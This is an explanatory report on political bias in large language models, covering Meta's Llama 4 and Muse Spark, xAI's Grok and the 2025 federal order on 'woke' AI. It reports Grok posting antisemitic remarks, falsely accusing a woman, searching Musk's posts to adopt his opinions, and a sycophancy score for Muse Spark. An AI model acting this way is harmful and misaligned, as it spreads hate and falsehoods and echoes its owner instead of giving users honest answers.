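A low even-handedness score is evidence that a model treats the two sides unequally, but it doesn't show which side the model favors. The survey by Stray and colleagues is evidence of a left lean in Llama 4 Maverick, because people on the more liberal side of an issue approved of its answers more than people on the other side did. Grok had almost no overall gap in approval, because it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. The researchers gave the models only minimal instructions, so Llama's gap might have been smaller with Meta's system prompt. Still, the survey found this difference between Llama and Grok a year after Meta had called the two models comparable.

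Neither test included Llama 3.3, so neither can show whether Llama 4 was an improvement. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues tested both generations in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). They told 43 models to act as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and to respond to real bills, court cases and survey questions. In the congressional test, each model voted yes, voted no or abstained on 1,221 bills. The researchers then placed the models on the same scale as the politicians, judges and voters who had given the real responses, using methods that political scientists developed for legislators.

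Llama 3.3 and both Llama 4 models received nearly identical scores on each topic, so Meta's changes between the two generations barely affected the positions Llama takes when it has to choose one. Meta's claim could still be true, because a forced vote does not show how a model writes when it is free to set out both sides. But the scores make it unlikely that Meta removed an underlying lean, so any improvement in Llama 4 was probably in how it presents an issue.

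Aldahoul and colleagues also found that models tend to look moderate only when their positions are averaged across topics. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. This is a problem for Meta's stated aim of "eliminating overall bias", because a model could achieve it by leaning hard in opposite directions on different topics.

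One of Meta's own models may be an exception to its claim that all leading LLMs had leaned left. Axios pointed to 2023 research by the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, in which Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers and ChatGPT the most left-leaning. That Llama was several versions older, so the finding does not show where Llama 3.3 stood, but it does suggest that earlier models varied more than Meta implied.

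### Was Meta courting the administration?

Critics such as Alex Hanna, who called the change an overture to the Trump administration, judged it partly by Meta's other actions. Gizmodo described Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as working hard to win the administration's favour in the hope of easing the company's regulatory problems. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its DEI policies. It also promoted Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

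*How Fox News learned to love Meta* (Ecarma, 2026) recounts Kaplan's interview on the Fox News programme *Fox & Friends*, days before Trump's inauguration. Kaplan said that Meta had failed to live up to Zuckerberg's belief in open discourse, and blamed government pressure during the Biden years to remove posts about vaccines and COVID-19. One host, Steve Doocy, remarked that "Historically, Big Tech companies have leaned to the left". Another told Kaplan that Meta would have to "re-establish trust" with conservatives. Three months later, Meta said almost the same thing about LLMs as Doocy had said about Big Tech companies, in almost the same words. The similarity may be a coincidence, but Meta's announcement would plainly have appealed to the programme's audience.

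Some writers on the left reject the complaint of liberal bias. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, argues that the right's accusations against AI developers continue a long history of insincere complaints about the media. Some of the people complaining may be insincere, but that doesn't explain why Democratic readers also saw a left slant in most companies' models.

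Researchers have also argued for Meta's aim independently of Meta and Trump. Two months before the Llama 4 announcement, Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argued that AI systems will soon be the main way people get information about politics and will inevitably influence it, so developers urgently need a clear and practical definition of neutrality. In a later study, Stray and colleagues add that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree. They would rather have one information source that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group. They don't want every AI to be neutral, and accept that there are good arguments for models built for advocacy.

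How urgent this is depends on how much a model's lean affects its users. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model, and the voters moved towards the model's position by 3.5 percentage points on average. But the whole effect came from models that the researchers had told to argue for one side, which moved people over 10 points further than uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect. The experiment did not measure the effects of years of daily use, but it gives more reason to worry about deliberate steering than about the default lean that Meta set out to reduce.

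Meta may have adopted a good aim for a self-serving reason. Its motive matters mainly because it affects how far its figures can be trusted. Meta stood to gain from announcing a smaller left lean, so it had an incentive to choose flattering tests, and it did not publish enough to rule out that it did so.

### The Starbuck settlement

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation in the same month that it released Llama 4. Starbuck was known for campaigns against DEI programmes at companies such as the tractor maker John Deere. According to the Californian broadcaster KION, he alleged that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sought $5 million in damages.

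The two sides settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, he and Kaplan wrote that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving Meta AI's accuracy and reducing its political bias since the company began talking to Starbuck, but they gave no figures. Starbuck told Fox News Digital that the work on AI training could become an industry standard and that he wanted Meta to use the highest-quality training materials. The British magazine Attitude reported that LGBTQ+ advocacy groups criticised the appointment and that Meta did not disclose whether it had paid him.

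The remedy does not match the complaint very well. Starbuck had sued over a false statement of fact about one person, and a chatbot can falsely accuse someone of a crime without being politically biased. His case would be evidence of political bias if Meta AI made such errors more often about conservatives than about progressives, but one case cannot establish that.

Starbuck campaigns for one side of several disputes on which Meta wants its models to be balanced. As an adviser he may still find real faults, and someone who distrusts a company's politics has a reason to look for them. But the Brookings researchers advise recruiting raters of different political backgrounds, and that advice applies equally to advisers.

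### Meta's claims for its later models

In 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its assistant with a new model, Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted on 8 April, Meta wrote that it had tested Muse Spark against its "policies to ensure ideological balance" and that the model was "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias". In the post, Meta no longer mentioned a left lean or "both sides".

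Meta had also changed how it trained models to follow its policies. It had previously taught them to handle specific scenarios one by one, for instance by refusing or pointing the user to a trusted source. For Muse Spark, it turned its guidelines, including those on "handling different viewpoints", into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them. Meta expects this to help in situations that its rules did not anticipate. That would be useful for political disputes, which change quickly, but Meta did not list the principles in the post, so outsiders can't judge what it means by balance.

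Meta promised that a separate report would cover all its evaluation results. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 140 pages long and includes scores for areas such as biological knowledge, hacking and deception, but neither its table of contents nor its scorecards list a test of political or ideological bias. The section on content safety gives no numbers, and its only examples are self-harm and violent crime. The closest test, of "cultural and pluralistic alignment", compares the model's accuracy across countries rather than between political sides. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July for the next version, lists no political test either. Meta therefore gave even less evidence for its claim about Muse Spark than for its claims about Llama 4, which at least included percentages.

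Both reports include scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This matters for neutrality because a model that agrees with each user may please both sides without giving either a balanced answer. In Meta's internal test, Muse Spark had a sycophancy rate of 62.9%, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July Meta reported 49.2% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 57.9% for the original model. These are general scores, and a model might be more or less sycophantic about politics.

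Researchers could test Llama 4 independently because anyone can download it. Muse Spark was at first available only in Meta's own products, but outside developers gained direct access with version 1.1. They could now run Anthropic's published prompts on it, though its answers might differ from those it gives in ordinary use. In Meta's tests of the original Muse Spark, 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks contained text suggesting that the model was being evaluated, compared with 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found only limited evidence that this changed the model's behaviour.

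## What has xAI meant by a truth-seeking, anti-"woke" Grok?

Elon Musk has promised a "truth-seeking" AI since his interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023. He and xAI have used the phrase for at least three aims: to be accurate even where most experts or news outlets disagree, to be willing to offend, and to correct what Musk sees as a left lean in other chatbots and in Grok itself. xAI also says Grok is committed to "political neutrality", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, but a model could meet all three aims without being neutral.

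xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). It released Grok 4.5 that month and Grok 4.6 in August, and by October researchers were testing Grok 4.7.

### Accuracy, offence and the left lean

The system prompt that xAI published in May 2025 shows the truth-seeking aim most clearly. dacoolaa's *xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts* quotes xAI's instructions to be "extremely skeptical", not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold only to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Such instructions make answers more accurate when the mainstream view is wrong but less accurate otherwise. They are also one-sided if the model doubts newspapers more than their critics.

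In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided they are well substantiated. The condition matters because a claim can be both offensive and false. But Americans mostly use "politically incorrect" for remarks that offend progressives, and xAI added no matching instruction about remarks that offend conservatives.

Musk has pursued the third aim mainly by complaining about particular answers. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok's statement was correct and had been true since at least 2001. Correcting the lean here would have made the answer less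 accurate. In a later post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk explained why he expected such a lean. He wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right, because "the right doesn't write very much".

In late 2025 xAI took a step towards the promised rewriting with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), the encyclopedia is meant partly to offer an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia.

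A model could get every fact right and still write better arguments for one party than for the other. It could also offend people constantly, but only on one side. And a developer who corrects a left lean has no reason to stop at the centre without measuring where it is. xAI came closer to neutrality with a less famous instruction from July 2025, which told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a user asks about a controversial subject.

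### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes one reply that called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned reports of high murder rates among white farmers. When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

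xAI gave its explanation the next evening. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* quotes the statement, in which xAI wrote that the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and had violated the company's "core values". The person had got round xAI's code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI promised stricter review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

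xAI's statement did not identify the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had himself accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide" of white people. That makes the choice of topic suggestive, but it does not show that he ordered the change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In both cases, on xAI's own account, an employee could alter what Grok told the public about politics without the company's approval.

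### The antisemitic posts of July

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend xAI added the instruction about politically incorrect claims and another to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users soon reported a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and spoke of "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for a Republican administration.

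By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. In one thread it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas, and commented on the surname "Steinberg" with "every damn time". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler. The accusation against the woman also appears to have been false. NPR found that what appeared to be the source video was already online in 2021, four years before the floods, and the account Grok had tagged seemed to have nothing to do with her.

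xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day and froze Grok's account on X in the evening. Early on Saturday 12 July it apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had introduced outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KEYT lists the instructions that xAI held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.

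This explanation is plausible, since a bot told to match the tone of a post is likely to answer a neo-Nazi in kind. But most outsiders had blamed a different instruction, the published line about politically incorrect claims. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the text xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend, appeared nowhere in its published prompt history. xAI had begun publishing its prompts two months earlier to win back trust.

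xAI deleted the outdated code but kept the instruction about politically incorrect claims in a revised form, which suggests that it did not regard that line as the main cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* prints the new wording, which required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI also told Grok to assume bias in the views of X users as well as the media. And if a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could now ignore the demand and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Here xAI treated truth-seeking and non-partisanship as a single thing.

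### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. The programmer Simon Willison paid for an account and asked the new model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, demanding a one-word answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduces the steps that the model displayed before it replied. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, searched the web for Musk's stance, and then searched X for Musk's own posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". It reasoned that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

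The behaviour was not consistent. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of arguments on both sides. But Willison was not the only person to notice Grok searching for Musk's views. AFP got a similar result when it asked whether humans should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025), and others saw Grok consult Musk's posts on immigration and abortion.

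Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's system prompt or search instructions. He guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion to look for from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI confirmed this, explaining that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

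xAI then told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a comment in the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it added that following developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. A line in a prompt can forbid the search, but it does not remove whatever in the model's training led it to treat its owner's opinion as its own.

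### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by putting 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer API. Its reporters ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates to recreate its earlier behaviour. The results below come from The Decoder's account and a passage of the Times article that FlowingData quotes.

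| Version in 2025 | What xAI had done | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Restored the prompt after the "white genocide" replies | Would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Withdrew that instruction | Said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
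| 11 July | Told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Said there were only two genders, and called the other idea "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These figures measure the direction of change, so an answer that moved right may still have been left of centre. The Times also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so much of the public version's tilt must have come from the instructions in its prompt.

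Brookings found a similar shift later in 2025. Its researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the results with those of a 2024 study by David Rozado that had used the same wording. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had clearly moved right on the Political Compass, but a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center classified it as an "establishment liberal". The researchers thought fine-tuning, a form of post-training, was the most likely cause of the shift. They also described a direct correction in July, after a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", a frequent concern of Musk's.

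### Where other tests place Grok

Most tests put Grok somewhat left of centre, though usually further right than its rivals. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, had Grok 4 and three other models take a definite stance on 2,500 political statements. On its scale, where 0.5 is the centre and 1 the far left, Grok averaged 0.655, Claude Opus 4 0.646, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.718 and GPT-4.1 0.745. Despite this moderate average, 67.9% of Grok's answers were strongly left or strongly right, and only 2.1% were centrist. For example, it strongly agreed both that free markets are the best way to lift people out of poverty and that the minimum wage should rise to $15. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* says that forcing the models to choose may have made Grok look more extreme.

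Promptfoo also concluded that Grok was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model was, but the evidence does not support this. Grok averaged 0.514 on questions about Musk and his companies, closer to the centre than its usual score, but the scale runs from left to right and does not measure criticism.

Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, close to neutral by that test's standard, four months after the MechaHitler posts. This doesn't contradict Promptfoo's result, because Anthropic measured whether the model helped both political sides equally, not what opinions it gave under pressure. However, readers surveyed by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall at about the same time judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models.

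Schaul found in June 2026 that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Washington Post's test. Even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning, 40% for Grok 4.3 according to The Decoder. On transgender rights, Grok argued only the right's side, which is also Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone had intervened on that topic. That may be so, but the test had so few questions that one match with Musk's views could also be chance.

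A different study found the opposite lean. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and reported in May 2026 that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

The most lopsided result came just before the November 2026 midterms, when the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each. Convovo let them search the web and told them not to hedge. In 林's (2026) analysis of the published data, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, Grok named a major-party candidate 1,038 times and chose the Republican in 952 of those answers (92%). GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of such answers. Grok also refused 375 times.

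A year earlier, Grok had faced the opposite complaint. On election day in November 2025, PJ Media's *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) accused it of "extreme pro-Democrat bias", partly because it had recommended voting yes on Proposition 50, a measure to redraw California's congressional districts in the Democrats' favour. Grok had justified that vote as the "truth-seeking view".

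Grok may have moved right in between, but Convovo's result depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps declined to answer the original question. So the 92% describes answers that a developer can get from Grok by insisting, which few voters would have seen.

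If truth-seeking means accuracy, tests of factual answers are more relevant than measures of political lean, and Grok has not done especially well on them. In the Forum AI study, nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained an error, compared with nearly 36% across the four chatbots. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested practical information about voting and rated 66% of Grok 4.3's answers accurate, specific and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark scored slightly lower than Grok.

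### An owner's power over a model's politics

Musk owns the company, the model and the network on which many people use it, so he is about as well placed as any owner could be to control a model's answers. He could change a single answer overnight, and a few sentences in a prompt shifted most of the answers in the Times' test within weeks. The changes needed no legal or outside approval, and users who did not read GitHub got no notice of them.

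Musk could change Grok quickly, but with much less precision. In the same weeks that Grok moved right on the economy, it moved left on abortion, and an attempt to make it blunter ended with it praising Hitler. Narrow changes to a model often have unintended effects on its other behaviour. After three years of Musk's complaints about "woke" answers, Grok still argued only the left's side in two-fifths of its answers to the Post. If Musk wanted a consistently conservative model, he still did not have one by the summer of 2026.

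The searches for Musk's posts are more worrying than the edits, because they show an owner's views entering a model's answers without any instruction to that effect. An outsider who checked the prompt for partisan orders would have found none. Users caught the behavior because the model displayed its searches. If Musk's opinions had been trained into Grok 4 instead, its answers could have been the same without leaving a trace.

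### Grok in the federal government

The US government began buying Grok while the July posts were still in the news. On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine days later Trump signed his order against "woke" AI.

In late August a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, urged the Office of Management and Budget, which issues purchasing guidance to agencies, to bar Grok from federal use. They argued that Grok failed the order's principles because it had a record of giving false, conspiratorial and antisemitic answers. In September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, still agreed a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months of access to Grok.

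The groups' case is stronger on truth-seeking than on neutrality. Grok's false claims about South Africa and the woman in the video were failures of accuracy, regardless of their political slant. But the order's neutrality principle targets partisan judgments that a developer intentionally encodes and does not disclose. xAI could reply that it did not intend the worst answers and that it publishes its prompts.

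The second half of that reply is weak because xAI had not published the instructions it blamed for the July posts. Convovo met a similar problem in October 2026. It added no system prompt of its own, but each request to Grok 4.7 contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers could not read or remove. The hidden text may only be directions for using the search tool, but a federal buyer checking Grok for undisclosed partisan instructions would need to see it.

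## What does the 2025 federal order require, and what became of it in contracts?

Executive Order 14319 covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy. The White House wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

An executive order binds federal agencies, so companies such as xAI and OpenAI have to follow this one only if an agency writes its terms into a contract. Trump therefore told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance and agencies to turn it into contract terms. The wording changed at nearly every step. By October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) had dropped the ban on partisan judgments from its standard clause, while the Energy Department and the Pentagon still applied both of the order's principles.

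### What counts as DEI

The White House says that DEI "in the AI context" includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex; manipulating how a model's outputs represent race or sex; incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias; and discriminating by race or sex.

The item about concepts is much harder to apply than the one about suppressing facts, which few people would defend a model for doing. A model that explains critical race theory to a student has to use the concept, and one that helps a personnel office investigate a complaint may need the idea of unconscious bias. The White House probably meant, though it did not write, that a model should not treat these ideas as settled truth.

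The list appears in the order's opening statement of purpose. The definitions section covers only four terms, including "agency" and "LLM", and doesn't define DEI. A statement of purpose can guide how officials read the rest of an order, but it doesn't require them to do anything. The part that sets requirements mentions DEI once, as an example of an ideological dogma.

### The two principles

Agencies may buy only LLMs built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles. The truth-seeking principle applies when users ask for facts or analysis, but not when they ask for a poem, for example. It requires the model to be truthful, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

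The order's principle of ideological neutrality requires an LLM to be neutral and nonpartisan and not to "manipulate" its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, with an exception for any judgment that is either "prompted by" the end user or "readily accessible" to that person.

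The word "intentionally" narrows the ban considerably, because a developer who fails to remove a lean that the model picked up from its training data has not encoded it on purpose. "Manipulate" also suggests a deliberate act. A model could therefore lean clearly to one side in every test and arguably still comply. But a developer who noticed the lean and deliberately steered the model past the centre to the other side would need the exception.

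### Compliance by disclosure

A judgment is "prompted by" the user when, for example, the user asks for a speech in favour of abortion rights. The other half of the exception, "readily accessible", covers judgments the user didn't ask for but can easily find out about. The White House told OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. It also told OMB to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

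Despite the order's title, this part works more like a labelling rule than a ban. A vendor can apparently sell the government a model with a built-in ideology if the vendor discloses it.

It is unclear who has to see the label. The end user is the employee who types a question or the member of the public who uses an agency's chatbot, but vendors send contract documents to a purchasing office. End users cannot readily access a system prompt kept in a procurement file.

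Disclosure can also fail to reveal why a model has a political lean. For example, nothing in Grok 4's system prompt explained why it searched for Musk's opinions.

### Exemptions, old contracts and costs

The White House told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence and military operations. An agency could therefore use a model that doesn't follow the principles to analyse intelligence, but not to answer the public's questions about passports. OMB later said that other policies govern AI in national security systems, but still encouraged agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable.

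Agencies must put the principles into every LLM contract they sign after OMB's guidance, but they have to revise older contracts only "to the extent practicable". The weaker requirement applies to the Defense Department's agreements with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and to GSA's deal for Grok, because the government made them all before the guidance came out.

A vendor that breaks these terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract over the violation, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the model. This was potentially the order's most severe penalty, because removing a model from dozens of connected systems could cost far more than the agency paid for it.

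The order includes the usual statement that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Groups such as Public Citizen, which asked OMB to bar Grok, can therefore complain to officials but cannot sue under the order alone.

### OMB asks for documents

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. OMB copied both of the order's principles almost word for word, including the exception for disclosed judgments, but left out the phrase "such as DEI". The order still contained the phrase, but an agency that took its contract language from the memo would not mention DEI.

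For every LLM, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask the vendor for a second, longer set of information. This includes system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, any training done outside the United States, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example of a bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method Anthropic had published a month earlier.

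OMB left the system prompt off the minimum list, although the White House had named it first among the documents a vendor could disclose. OMB also set no passing score. Llama 4's 66% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% would both count as test results, and each agency would have to decide whether 66% was good enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit any particular LLM and requires only information about how the vendor built, trained and modified it.

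OMB did give the documents some legal force by telling agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB also recognised that the principles matter more for some uses than others. For example, it expected truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

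The order did not cover image models such as Gemini's, but OMB told agencies to apply its guidance, where practicable, when they buy tools that generate images or voices. OMB exempted models that agencies get under free, open-source licences, though agencies should still check these before use.

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which had to include a process for employees to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date.

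Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supports the memo's aims but thinks vendors can satisfy it too easily. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that OMB did not specify how detailed a model card must be. xAI published no card when it first released Grok 4. In a later card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce the bias. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias", yet it might still satisfy OMB's minimum.

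Hickok also objects that vendors test their own models and that the memo sends users' complaints to the vendor. The second objection is only partly right, because agencies must also set up their own reporting process. But OMB did not require independent testing, so vendors can choose tests that their models do well on.

### GSA adds tests of its own

GSA's wording matters more than most agencies' because the whole government buys through GSA's contracts. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the Federal Supply Schedule among the contracts GSA meant its wording to cover. The Schedule is a catalogue of companies from which other agencies can order at prices GSA has already negotiated.

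GSA circulated a first draft of its AI clause in January 2026, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). On 6 March it released the version that caused the dispute, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports. Much of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerned who owns government data and how vendors must protect it, but one part turned the order's principles into contract terms.

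GSA put the DEI example back, spelling it out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but left out the exception. Vendors could no longer comply by disclosing a model's ideology, and the clause did not expressly exempt one-sided answers that users requested. Read literally, the clause might bar a model from drafting the best case against an agency's policy at that agency's request, if the developer had trained the model to write such arguments. GSA probably did not intend this.

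GSA softened the duty by requiring only "commercial efforts", a term it did not define, to ensure that the model followed the principles. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the terms on data rights, privacy and updates for a particular order, but not the terms on the principles.

The draft also gave the government the right to run automated tests on a model at any time, "using its own benchmarks". The tests could look for bias, untruthful answers, safety problems, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. GSA did not have to show vendors the questions or the scoring method, and it could decide whether to give them the results.

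These tests would have answered Hickok's objection to companies testing themselves. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a company that knows them can train its model to do well on those questions alone. But a vendor needs to know what the government means by bias, because the GPT-5 family looked nearly unbiased on one test and strongly left-leaning on another. GSA could have published its definitions and scoring rules while keeping the questions secret.

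Under the draft, a vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit. The draft did not give the vendor time to fix the problem first, although the order required it.

Another term would have prevented a model from refusing a government request on the basis of its developer's "discretionary policies". This went well beyond political neutrality, but it would also have covered political refusals. For example, a developer's policy against writing campaign material would not have allowed its model to refuse such a request from an agency.

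### The Energy Department's neutral default

On 8 May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave contracting officers the department's own contract clause. The accompanying letter copies OMB's definition of neutrality, including its exception. The clause, which is what binds contractors, uses a different definition, under which a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior".

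The Energy Department's clause is closer to the ordinary meaning of neutrality than the order is. It treats all ideologies alike and doesn't mention DEI. It lets a user ask for a particular perspective, which GSA's March draft did not expressly allow. It also applies to bias whether or not anyone intended it. A model that consistently favours one party because of the text it learned from breaks the clause, though it probably complies with the White House's ban on intentional judgments.

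The department therefore set a standard that many current models might fail. GPT-5.5, for example, favoured the left in most of its answers in the LessWrong replication, and a contracting officer could reasonably call that systematic. The ban on disfavouring any "viewpoint" is stricter, since an accurate answer about vaccines disfavours the viewpoint that they don't work. The department presumably didn't mean to ban such answers, since the clause also requires factual ones, but it made no exception for false viewpoints.

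Contractors must test for bias regularly, using paired prompts where feasible, and give the department summary results on request. They must check at least once a year that the model still complies, unless the department sets another schedule. The tests cover "demographic" as well as ideological bias, so the clause includes both meanings of bias on which the Biden and Trump orders differ. If the department finds a material, systematic bias, the contractor must correct it for free. A contractor that doesn't do so within a set period may lose payment, get a bad performance record or lose the contract.

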